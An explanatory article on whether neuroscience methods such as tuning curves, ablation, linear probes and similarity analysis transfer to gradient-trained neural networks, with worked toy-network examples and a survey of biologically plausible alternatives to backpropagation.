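# Do neuroscience methods work on neural networks trained by gradient descent?

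## Which methods are in question, and what would it mean for them to transfer?

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Engineers decide which units connect to which. The strengths of these connections start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network does its task well. Networks trained this way can recognise faces and write software, but for the most part nobody can say how they do it.

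Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work by recording how units respond, switching parts of a network off and comparing the activity of one network with that of another. Systems neuroscientists, who study how groups of neurons produce perception and behaviour, use many similar methods. For example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped what cells in the visual cortex respond to and found some that respond to edges. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes the same kind of mapping as a standard method for artificial networks too.

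Whether the borrowing is sound is another matter. Brains are products of evolution and of development, which works mainly through local learning rules, whereas most artificial networks come out of random starting values and a procedure called gradient descent. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, takes up this worry and treats it as a question for experiment. (Lindsay's main interest runs the other way: if the methods do apply to artificial networks, neuroscientists can use those networks to find out which of their own methods are any good.)

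### A network small enough to compute by hand

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice of function, ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation for that input. Units sit in layers, and in the simplest arrangement each layer receives numbers only from the layer before it. In the notation of Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

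new activations = f(W × old activations + b)

Here W is the grid of weights coming into the layer, f is the nonlinear function, and b is a list of constants, all zero in the example below.

Take a network with two inputs, the brightness of a left pixel and of a right pixel. It has two units, A and B, in a middle layer, and one output, which simply adds up what it receives. The task is to give the total brightness. Suppose the random draw gives A the weights 0.5 and 0.5, gives B the weights 1 and −1, and connects A and B to the output with weights 1 and 0.4. Now feed in a left pixel of 2 and a right pixel of 1:

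- A = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5
- B = 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1
- output = 1 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.9

The right answer is 3, so the output is 1.1 too low. Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight grew slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Yang and Wang measure the error as half the squared difference between output and target, so the step for a weight leading into the output is the learning rate times the shortfall times the activation passing through that weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, A's output weight rises by 0.1 × 1.1 × 1.5 = 0.165, to 1.165, and B's rises by 0.11, to 0.51.

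The change to each weight further back uses the pixel's brightness instead of the activation, and is also multiplied by the strength of the unit's connection to the output, which determines how much a change in the unit affects the output. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes such factors, working backwards from the output. A's weights become 0.72 and 0.61, and B's become 1.088 and −0.956. With the same two pixels as input, the output is now 3.01.

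That is one unusually lucky step on one example. Real training repeats the step over many examples, usually in small random batches, hence the "stochastic" in stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Real networks are also much bigger. AlexNet, the image classifier that showed in 2012 what such networks could do, has eight layers and, Barrett and colleagues note, 60 million parameters.

### The methods and their counterparts

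Many of the methods exist in both fields, often under two names. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, survey a large number of them. The main pairs are these:

| In neuroscience | In interpretability | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curve | Feature visualisation | Finds out which inputs make a neuron or unit respond most |
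| Lesion | Ablation | Switches a part off and measures what changes in the behaviour |
| Stimulation | Activation steering | Pushes activity up or down and watches the behaviour |
| Decoding | Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier to read some variable from the activity |
| Dimensionality reduction | Dimensionality reduction | Compresses the activity of many neurons or units into a few dimensions |
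| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | RSA and centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Compares two systems by which inputs produce similar activity in each |
| Wiring map (connectome) | Circuit analysis | Traces connections to work out how the parts produce a behaviour together |

Some of these pairs are nearly the same method. A linear probe is a decoder, and dimensionality reduction has the same name in both fields. RSA began as a way to compare recordings from different kinds of brain imaging, and it requires only a system's responses to a set of inputs.

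Other parallels between the two fields' methods are looser. A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against a quantity the experimenter picked in advance, such as the angle of a bar. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, instead generate images that show what parts of an image classifier respond to. The usual procedure starts from random noise and gradually changes it to raise a chosen unit's activation. This requires knowing how the activation depends on every pixel, so neuroscientists who want such images for a real neuron have to use an artificial network as a model of the brain.

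Steering, too, usually acts on a pattern spread over many units, whereas an electrode acts on whatever cells are near it. In the best-known case, Anthropic's researchers turned up the activity related to the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude, and the company released that version for a short time in 2024. The neuroscientist who blogs as ccli recalls in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) that the model's answers came back to the bridge whatever the question was.

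The biggest difference, which the table doesn't show, is between the two methods in the last row. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, whereas circuit analysis starts from the weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in those weights. Sparse autoencoders, a prominent interpretability method, have no row in the table. Researchers use them to look for more features than there are units, and He and colleagues remark that this makes them in some ways the opposite of dimensionality reduction.

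### Three meanings of "transfer"

The claim that one of these methods transfers to artificial networks may mean only that researchers can run it there and get a result. It may instead mean that the conclusions they draw from the result are true of the network, or that the result is comparable with results from brains. People switch between these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

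A method can only be run on data of the right form, and Lindsay points out that artificial networks don't provide it for a few common neuroscience analyses. For example, neuroscientists study noise correlations, the tendency of neurons to fluctuate together from one trial to the next when the stimulus stays the same. Most artificial networks give exactly the same response every time, so there are no fluctuations to correlate. A researcher could add noise, but the choice of noise would probably affect the result. Analyses of oscillations and of local field potentials (the summed electrical activity around an electrode) have similar problems. The methods in the table can all be run on artificial networks.

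A method can run correctly and still lead to a false conclusion, as the two-pixel network shows. Suppose training ends with zero error. Unit A has weights 1 and 1 and an output weight of 1, so it adds the pixels and passes on the sum. Unit B still has roughly its initial weights, say 1 and −1, but its output weight is now 0.

| Left pixel | Right pixel | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
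| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Unit B is inactive unless the left pixel is brighter than the right, and then its activation grows with the difference. A linear probe on the middle layer can read off "left is brighter than right" without error. The network does not use this comparison to compute its answer, although a researcher would naturally conclude from these results that it does. Nothing receives B's activation, so ablating B leaves every output unchanged. B's tuning is left over from the random initial weights, and further training won't remove it because the error is already zero for every possible pair of pixels, which leaves gradient descent with nothing to correct.

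In a large network the same mistake is easier to make, because nobody can understand the weights at a glance. As He and colleagues warn, a probe may detect something that is merely correlated with the variable of interest, and even when it has found the right variable, only an intervention can show that the network needs it. They quote the neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation."

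Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, add that a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself. Their extreme case is an image-captioning system in which engineers freeze an image network and train a language model on top of it to write captions. The language model is formally a probe, but it would be odd to take its fluent captions as proof that the image network represents English sentences. This risk is the main argument for keeping probes simple, although a linear probe will miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly.

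The same problems arise in brains. In mice, researchers can decode what the animal sees and what state it is in from populations of neurons all over the brain, including areas that nobody has shown to matter for the behaviour under study. So when a probe misleads on an artificial network, the fault may well be in inferring that the system uses information because the information is there, and that inference is just as unreliable for a brain. Researchers can catch the mistake faster in an artificial network.

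A method can work on an artificial network even if its findings there aren't comparable to findings about brains. Lindsay imagines two animals of different species doing the same task. A good method should work on both, and it may well reveal that they solve the task differently. Similarly, a method that leads to true conclusions about an artificial network is no worse if those conclusions reveal nothing about brains.

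Agreement between the results is also hard to interpret. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a 2026 critique of similarity analysis, compares networks trained on images of handwritten digits. RSA and CKA could not tell them apart, even though the networks differed in how sharply their units were tuned and in the structure of their circuits. A network and a brain area could therefore get a high similarity score and still differ in these ways. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) makes a related point with Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the positions of the planets without describing the right mechanism.

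An engineer who wants to know why a language model gives false answers can do without comparability, but many neuroscientists can't. At Cosyne 2026, a large computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah argued in a keynote that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. ccli, who attended the talk, broadly agreed with both claims but thought Olah had misjudged his audience. On ccli's account, the scientists who mainly want to understand intelligent systems have mostly moved to AI, and the ones still at such conferences want to know about animals.

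### What full access gives, and what it leaves open

In the short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah, who used to lead interpretability research at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, lists reasons why artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains.

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network for as many inputs as they like, and it is not unusual to use millions. The recordings have no noise, and researchers can record the same units again the next day. They also have all the weights, whereas even a complete wiring map of a brain would leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits.

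Image networks also have much less to study, because many units are copies that share the same weights and differ only in which part of the image they cover. Olah puts the early visual layers of the much-studied network InceptionV1 at about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex.

Researchers can also build an input from scratch that strongly activates a chosen unit, and everything in that input is there because it raised the activation. They can ablate a unit, fix its activation at any value or rewrite its weights. One team reimplemented a large piece of a network from scratch and spliced it back in. Different researchers can study the same network, so anyone who looks up unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 will find the same car detector, whereas even the laboratory that reports a biological neuron soon loses access to it.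 Olah adds that no animal has to suffer in this research.

These advantages help researchers observe and intervene, but a valid inference also needs a reason to think that the observation would have been different if the conclusion were false. Recording unit B on a million more pairs of pixels would measure its tuning curve more precisely but wouldn't show whether the output depends on B, because B would have the same tuning either way. Ablating B is a better test, because the output would change if B mattered. This assumes that other parts of the network don't compensate for the loss of B. He et al. mention networks that repair themselves in this way, and in those networks an unchanged output would be much weaker evidence that B didn't matter.

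In the two-pixel network, a sceptic can skip all this and read the answer from the weights, because B's connection to the output is zero. Olah's essay expresses high hopes for this approach but acknowledges that reading weights is tricky, and it has turned out to be considerably so. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examine apparent connections between features that arise because the network represents more features than it has units. They now regard these as a central obstacle to going from explaining one particular output to reasoning about the whole model.

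Researchers must also choose what to count as a part before any analysis starts: single units, directions in activation space, or whole circuits. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an analysis built on the wrong parts is bound to fail. Complete access to a network doesn't settle the choice, because the same weights and activations can be described in terms of any of these parts.

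Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2018 that better experimental tools are "necessary, but not sufficient", and the record so far supports this. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) observes that people know a language model's hardware, sequence of matrix multiplications and training objective, yet its abilities still surprise them. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) notes that a decade of great advances in recording brain activity has not produced a theory of how neural activity gives rise to intelligent behaviour.

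When an analysis of a brain leaves something unexplained, researchers can always blame a region they didn't record or a chemical signal they didn't measure. They can't do this with an artificial network, where everything can be recorded, so the analysis itself becomes suspect. Lindsay counts this as a reason to try the methods on artificial networks.

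## How does a network trained by gradient descent differ from a brain?

Some methods would mislead on any system, as decoding did with unit B. To show that a failure is specific to artificial networks, a researcher has to find a difference between networks and brains and show that the method depends on it. The learning rule gets most of the attention, because for decades most neuroscientists thought that living tissue could not run backpropagation. But brains also don't start from random numbers, and their cells face physical limits that numbers in a computer don't.

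### Why backpropagation looks impossible in a brain

In the training step on the two-pixel network, the left pixel had a brightness of 2 and the right pixel had a brightness of 1. Middle units A and B had activations of 1.5 and 1 and output weights of 1 and 0.4, so the output was 1.9, which was 1.1 too low. Backpropagation multiplies this error by each middle unit's output weight to get that unit's error, which is 1.1 for A and 0.44 for B. The weight from the left pixel to B then grows by the learning rate times B's error times the pixel's brightness, which is 0.1 × 0.44 × 2 = 0.088.

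(Backpropagation also multiplies each unit's error by the slope of the nonlinear function. For ReLU the slope is 1 when the unit is active, as A and B both are, and 0 when it is silent.) In a deeper network the errors pass back layer by layer:

errors in one layer = Wᵀ × errors in the next layer

The T means that the rows and columns of the weight grid W swap places, so that the same weights run backwards.

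Suppose the connection from the left pixel to B is a synapse. The activities of the two cells it joins, 2 and 1, are available there, and biologists believe that synapses use local signals of this kind to change their strength. But the correct change of 0.088 depends on B's error of 0.44, which is calculated from two numbers that are not available at the synapse.

The first is 0.4, the strength of a different synapse on the far side of B. Stephen Grossberg called the problem of getting that strength to where it is needed the weight transport problem. Signals do travel back along axons, but Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, point out that they are orders of magnitude too slow to carry the errors. A separate return pathway could carry them, but its weights would have to match the forward ones and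 keep matching as those changed. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, report that cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance predicts, but not always. Even where they do, nothing obvious would keep the two strengths equal.

The other number is the error of 1.1, which exists only at the output, where a program outside the network computes it. This is no great problem for weights that lead straight into the output, since their update, as Yang and Wang note, uses only the output's own error and the incoming activity. It becomes a problem for the weights one layer back.

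A network's forward pass has to finish before its backward pass can start, and the network must store its activations in the meantime, whereas cortical neurons send signals up and down the hierarchy simultaneously. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) describes the resulting risk that activity from higher areas could interfere with sensory responses in lower ones, and that sensory information could be mistaken for information about errors.

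In *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*, Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024) add two more objections, that real neurons send spikes instead of continuous values and that biological error signals don't usually have a plus or minus sign. They also observe that researchers disagree about what "biologically plausible" means, so a new learning rule can easily meet at least one definition.

### Three rules that need less

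The oldest alternative is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides are active together:

change in weight = learning rate × receiving activity × sending activity

Both activities are available at the synapse, and the Hebbian rule needs no backward weights, error or separate phases. It also doesn't use the target. In the two-pixel network, repeated Hebbian steps on the same pair of pixels increase the output from 1.9 to 3.8 and then to 9.8, because stronger weights produce more activity, which strengthens the weights further.

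Adding a forgetting term stops the runaway growth. Lv and colleagues' version subtracts the current weight from the sending activity in the formula, so a unit's weights drift towards the input patterns that often activate it. Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024), in *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity*, recount that Erkki Oja showed in 1982 how a single linear unit with such a term learns the first principal component of its inputs, the direction in which they vary most. Their own network combines Hebbian learning with competition between units and a rule for rewiring connections. With a linear classifier on top, it did about as well as conventional multi-layer networks on several standard benchmarks. Hebbian rules can therefore find useful structure in data, but on their own they have no way to favour total brightness over any other property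 of the pixels.

Feedback alignment keeps the target and gives up only the matching weights. The error travels back through fixed random connections, which never change:

errors in the middle layer = R × output error

R is the random grid that replaces Wᵀ. Suppose its values are 0.3 for A and −0.5 for B. Then A's error is 0.33 and B's is −0.55. B's error has the wrong sign, because a more active B would have raised the output, so B's left-pixel weight falls by 0.11 when it should have grown. The output still improves, from 1.9 to 2.31, because the corrections to A and to the output weights more than offset this mistake.

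Lillicrap and colleagues show that the random signal only has to point within 90 degrees of backpropagation's on average, and here the angle is about 81. They also show that the angle shrinks during training. The random feedback shapes the middle layer's activity, and the output weights grow in proportion to that activity, so they gradually come to resemble the feedback weights. In the example, A's activity rises and B's falls, so A's output weight grows 2.3 times as fast as B's on the next step, compared with 1.5 times on the first. On handwritten digits, a network trained this way had a final test error of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation.

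Lv and colleagues report that the method does markedly worse in deeper image networks. A newer proposal lets the feedback weights learn. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for pairs of neurons that connect both ways. If one connection is stronger, the neuron it leads to tends to respond to a spike sooner than its partner does. Both synapses are exposed to the same spikes, so the timing difference is available at each, and the rule uses it to bring their strengths closer together. If only the feedback synapse follows the rule, its strength comes to match that of the forward synapse. The rule needs noise, because without random firing the timing differences would reveal much less about the connection strengths.

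Predictive coding tackles the global error. Every unit has an activity and a local error, the gap between that activity and what the layer before predicts. During learning the network holds the input and the target fixed, and the activities in between shift until the sum of the squared errors is as small as it can be. Only then do the weights change. In a slightly simplified form of the equations in Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, with the nonlinear function left out:

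- error = activity − W × activity in the layer before
- change in activity = step size × (−error + Wᵀ × errors in the next layer)
- change in weight = learning rate × error of the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

When the output is fixed at 3, A's activity in the two-pixel network settles at 2.01 instead of 1.5, and B's at 1.20 instead of 1. The errors are then 0.509 at the output, 0.509 at A and 0.204 at B. The errors at A and B are exactly backpropagation's errors of 1.1 and 0.44 divided by 2.16, which is one plus the sum of the squared output weights.

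The weight change uses only signals at the two ends of the connection, so no outside program has to supply errors. But the rule for activities still contains Wᵀ, so the forward weights have to match the feedback weights, and the weights still can't change until the activities settle. The same rules run all the time, and when there is no target, the errors fade to zero and the weights stop changing. Learning therefore needs no external signal to start it, which Whittington and Bogacz consider an advantage of the model. They also concede that the model pairs each error cell with exactly one activity cell, whereas real neurons connect much more diffusely.

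| Rule | Change in B's left-pixel weight | Output after one step (target 3) | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | +0.088 | 3.01 | None |
| Hebbian | +0.2 | 3.78 | All three, but it ignores the target |
| Feedback alignment | −0.11 | 2.31 | Reuse of the forward weights |
| Predictive coding | +0.041 | 2.44 | Global error signal |

Separate phases have been the hardest of the three to eliminate. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) present a model without them in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*. The model has one population of cells for errors and another for representations, both active continuously, and its dynamics approximate backpropagation across many cortical areas.

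### Does the rule change what the network ends up with?

A researcher who records from a trained network has its weights and activations. For most methods, the learning rule that produced those weights matters only if a different rule would have produced different weights.

Under some conditions, predictive coding, a local learning rule that the brain might use, changes a network's weights in nearly the same way as backpropagation. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proves for linear networks that the two rules' weight changes converge when layers are much wider than the network is deep. The relative difference shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. Experiments with nonlinear image networks and transformers (the architecture behind language models) also showed close agreement at large width. The paper suggests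 that the brain, which is much wider than it is deep, could implement backpropagation this way. Deep networks used to be hard to train with predictive coding, but *μPC* (2025) reports reliable training of networks with more than 100 layers, apparently a first for a local rule.

In small networks the two rules can change the weights differently, and Song and colleagues think predictive coding does better. They imagine a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the whole path from the river to the sound, including the part shared with the smell, so the bear now expects a weaker smell of salmon. Under predictive coding, the shared unit's activity drops before any weight changes. If every weight is 1, the activity settles at two thirds, and the predicted smell is a third too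 weak. The connection to the smell then gets stronger, which makes up for some of the loss. In their simulations this reduced interference and sped up learning, and the model reproduced several findings from experiments on humans and rats that backpropagation did not.

The biological implausibility of backpropagation is therefore weaker evidence against the borrowed methods than it first appears, because an algorithm that a brain could not run can still produce much the same network as one that it could. Researchers have also tested whether recordings from a network can show which learning rule trained it.

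Brains and artificial networks may also differ in where errors travel, which is more of a problem. In an ordinary artificial network, the training program computes errors separately from the activations and discards them, and after training there are none. In predictive coding, errors are neural activity. If the cortex works at all like this, some of the cells a neuroscientist records carry errors, and their tuning curves will look odd to anyone who assumes they represent the stimulus.

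### Does the cortex send errors to single neurons?

Until recently the evidence was indirect. Many neurons respond to unexpected events. Max and colleagues cite such mismatch responses in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, and within the cortex they point especially to pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. But these responses may indicate only that something unexpected happened. Backpropagation needs a signal that specifies whether each neuron's own activity should have been higher or lower.

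An experimenter looking for such a signal has to know which way each neuron ought to change, and nobody knows this for natural behaviour. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and their colleagues at MIT therefore chose the direction for each neuron themselves. The McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* describes how they connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a visual display. The mouse got a sugary reward when one group of these neurons became more active and the other group less. The mice learned to do this within a week.

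Meanwhile, the team recorded from the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The two groups of neurons had opposite roles in the task, and their dendrites received opposite signals. When the researchers inhibited these signals, the mice failed to learn. Harnett calls this result the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from instructions specific to single neurons.

A reward chemical such as dopamine, spread over a large group of cells, could not by itself produce opposite signals in neighbouring neurons. The result therefore removes one of the main reasons for thinking that brains can't do anything like backpropagation, but it doesn't identify the algorithm the brain uses. The experimenters had linked these neurons directly to the outcome, so nobody yet knows whether such signals can pass back through several stages of processing, which is the hard part. Inhibiting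 dendrites may also disturb more than the teaching signal.

Other parts of the brain may use other rules. Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, reconstructed the wiring of Area X, a region that songbirds use in learning to sing. The wiring fitted a variant of node perturbation, a form of trial and error in which activity varies at random. When a variation leads to a better result, the connections that were active at the time change to make that variation more likely. This method needs only one overall score, but it is slow in big networks because each neuron's contribution is hard to separate from the others'.

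### Random weights and genomes

Animals start life with some useful behaviour. A spider can hunt soon after hatching, and a foal stands within hours of birth. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues from examples like these that most animal behaviour comes mainly from innate wiring. On this view, training an artificial network corresponds at least as much to evolution as to the learning an animal does in its lifetime.

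The genome can't list every connection in the brain, though. Zador puts the human brain at about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take some 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. Even if every letter described the brain, that would be too small by a factor of roughly 600,000. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome must instead encode compact rules for wiring, such as "connect cells of this type to nearby cells of that type". He suspects that the limit is useful because it favours circuits that work in general over ones that fit a single case.

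In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, learns from scratch. He means that these parts initially produce nothing useful to the animal, much like a network with random weights, and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. In his account, the innate behaviour of newborns comes mostly from the remaining few per cent, the brainstem and hypothalamus. The genome still specifies the cortex's learning algorithm, its large-scale connections and the signals that train it, so Byrnes doesn't claim that the cortex is a blank slate.

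The two positions are closer than they seem, and differ mainly on whether the cortex's innate rules contain anything specific about the world. The bottleneck fits a genome that stores a learning algorithm at least as well as one that stores knowledge, because a learning algorithm is short. The spider example is a weak objection to a theory about the mammalian cortex.

This dispute is hard to settle by studying newborns, because tuning that is present before an animal sees anything could still be learned. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1963 that some cells in the visual cortex of kittens with no visual experience already preferred bars at particular angles. This seems to support Zador, but waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open, and a learning algorithm could use them as training data.

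This difference matters to the methods because an untrained network can serve as a baseline. Researchers who find tuned units in a trained network can run the same analysis on an untrained copy to measure how much of the tuning comes from the architecture and the random initial weights. No untrained copy of a brain exists. The closest is a newborn's brain, which evolution and spontaneous activity have already shaped. If Zador is right, two animals of one species also share much detailed structure, so a finding in one is likely to hold in the other. Two networks with different random initial weights share their architecture and task, and anything else they have in common must come from training.

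### Lazy and rich training

How much of the random start survives depends partly on how large the initial weights are. Consider a network with one input, fixed at 1, and two middle units, C and D. The task is to output 1. Each unit contributes its incoming weight times its outgoing weight. Suppose that C starts with weights s and s and D with s and −s, so that their contributions cancel and the output is 0. Gradient descent in very small steps then gives the following:

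| | Large start (s = 10) | Small start (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| C's weights after training | 10.025 and 10.025 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| D's weights after training | 9.975 and −9.975 | 0.01 and −0.01 |
| C's contribution | 100.5 | 1.0001 |
| D's contribution | −99.5 | −0.0001 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Output without D | 100.5 | 1.0001 |

When the weights start large, each one changes by only a quarter of one per cent. The outgoing weights are so big that this tiny change corrects the output, and learning then stops because no error remains. Researchers call this lazy training. When the weights start small, C's weights have to grow tenfold and D's have to shrink to a tenth of their initial size. This is called rich training, or feature learning, and it produces a network whose structure reflects the task.

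The two networks do the same thing, but removing D severely impairs the first and leaves the second practically unchanged. In the first network, D only cancels a random surplus in C, so it would be wrong to conclude from the impairment that D does something important. A tuning study would find two strongly active units in the first network and one in the second.

The regime depends on initial weight scale and also on how a network's output scales with its width, which Innocenti and colleagues use to define the two regimes. In a very wide network, thousands of units can each change slightly and together correct the output, so no single unit has to learn anything. Dividing the output by an extra factor that grows with the square root of the width prevents this, because the middle layers then have to change noticeably however wide they are. A constant in that factor sets how rich the training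 is, so real networks can lie anywhere between the extremes.

Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach found that image networks perform worse when training is lazy (*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, 2019). This is reassuring for interpretability, since the networks people most want to understand have presumably learned features. Those features may still not be clean, as the leftover tuning of unit B showed. Nobody has established where the brain lies on the scale from lazy training to feature learning.

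### What cells have to put up with

A computer can store a negative number in the same amount of memory as a positive one. A neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes per second, so it can't signal "the opposite" simply by making its firing rate negative. ReLU units can't output negative values either, but many other units can, and activations inside language models are often negative.

Most cortical neurons also either excite all the neurons they connect to or inhibit all of them, a regularity known as Dale's law. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) expresses the law as the condition that each column of the grid W, which holds one neuron's outgoing weights, has a fixed sign. The two-pixel network breaks the law at the start, when the right pixel excites A with a weight of 0.5 and inhibits B with a weight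 of −1. A brain would need an extra inhibitory cell between the right pixel and B. Dale's law helps researchers who trace wiring, because a cell's type indicates the sign of its connections even when a map doesn't record it.

Brains have limited resources for activity and wiring, and both are sparse. Ravichandran and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of cortical neurons fire at any moment and that only about one in a million of the possible connections in the human cortex exists. Those connections are mostly local and clustered. In a standard artificial layer, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and neighbouring units have no more in common than distant ones. An electrode or lesion in a small patch of cortex therefore affects cells that tend to work together, while a standard artificial layer has no equivalent patch. Because neurons have limited energy and can't fire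 at negative rates, brains may also align features with single neurons, which would make tuning curves more informative in brains than in networks without those limits.

Neurons communicate in spikes and are noisy. Gierlich and colleagues list heat, random openings of ion channels and constant, irregular background spikes among the causes. Even neurons of one type differ in shape and excitability. The importance of the spikes themselves is open to dispute. Ravichandran and colleagues argue that spike timing in the cortex is so irregular that models based on average firing rates remain reasonable, and most methods shared by neuroscience and research on artificial networks use rates anyway.

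Finally, a neuron may be the wrong thing to compare with an artificial unit. Max and colleagues model each pyramidal cell with three compartments, one for its main signal, one that receives representations, and one that receives errors. Whittington and Bogacz mention a proposal that the dendrites of a single neuron approximate a small network. If so, a tuning curve measured at the cell body describes the output of that network, while an artificial unit's tuning curve describes one weighted sum.

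| Difference | Method at risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors may be part of neural activity in brains, but stay outside a network's activations | Tuning curves, decoding | In a brain, a teaching signal can pass for a response to the stimulus |
| Networks start from random weights, and some random structure survives training | Tuning curves, linear probes, similarity scores | The method picks up structure that training never created |
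| Lazy training leaves large contributions that cancel | Ablation | Removing a unit does great damage although the unit has no function of its own |
| Animals of one species share innate structure | Any method that generalises from one individual | A finding in one network may not hold after a different random start |
| Activity in brains is sparse and never negative | Tuning curves of single units | A network's features may not line up with its units |
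| Brain wiring is local and clustered | Lesions, stimulation | An arbitrary group of units is not a working part in the way a patch of cortex may be |
| Cortical cells come in types with fixed signs | Circuit analysis | A unit that both excites and inhibits has no single role to infer from its type |
| Neurons are noisy | Similarity scores, noise correlations | Noise lowers scores for brains but not for networks, and networks have no fluctuations to correlate |
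| One neuron may compute as much as several units | Any comparison of neurons with units | The two analyses describe parts of different size |

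## Do evolved and gradient-trained networks with the same behaviour work the same way inside?

For the simplest networks, a line of algebra shows that a task has infinitely many solutions. If a task had only one sensible solution, any two systems that did it perfectly would work alike inside, so it might not matter much that brains and artificial networks come about in very different ways.

### One behaviour, many interiors

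Take a network with two grids of weights, W1 and W2, and no nonlinear function, so that its outputs are W2 × W1 × inputs. Choose any grid Q that has an inverse, meaning a grid Q⁻¹ that undoes what Q does. Then:

(W2 × Q⁻¹) × (Q × W1) = W2 × W1

The network on the left has different weights and different activations in its middle layer, but it gives the same outputs for every possible input.

Suppose the task is to give the total brightness of two pixels and also the difference between them. The obvious network has one middle unit for each. Using the Q with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) turns it into the second network here:

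| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Middle unit 1 | left + right | 3 × left + right |
| Middle unit 2 | left − right | 2 × left |
| Output for the total | unit 1 | unit 1 − unit 2 |
| Output for the difference | unit 2 | 2 × unit 2 − unit 1 |
| Middle activations for pixels 2 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 7 and 4 |
| Outputs for pixels 2 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Similarity of "only left lit" and "only right lit" | 0 | 0.83 |

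The similarity in the last row is the cosine of the angle between the two patterns of middle-layer activation, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher recording from the second network would find no unit for the total or the difference, and would conclude that the network treats the two single-pixel inputs as nearly alike.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the optimal solutions for two-layer linear networks. They found that, in general, the similarities between the middle-layer patterns for different inputs can be almost anything. For example, they took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that made the items' middle-layer patterns together form the shape of an elephant, and the network still did its task perfectly. They call such representations task-agnostic because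 the similarities depend on which weights the network happens to have. In a task-specific representation, the training data alone determine the similarities.

The task-specific solutions minimise either the sum of all squared weights or the sum of the squared middle-layer activations and squared output weights. Having to cope with noise in the weights pushes a network towards them, because the extra error from such noise grows with the second of these sums. For the two single-pixel inputs, that sum is 6 in the first network above and 21 in the second, so a little noise in the weights adds 3.5 times as much error to the second. The lowest possible value is about 5.7, and every network that reaches it gives the two inputs a similarity of 0. Having to do well on new data or noisy inputs doesn't push a network towards the task-specific solutions, since every choice of Q gives the same answers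 on those inputs too.

Even then, the individual units can differ between networks. A network whose middle units carry the left and right pixels separately, each multiplied by √2, also has a sum of 6 and a similarity of 0. So in linear networks, noise in the weights can make similarities informative about the task while tuning curves stay arbitrary.

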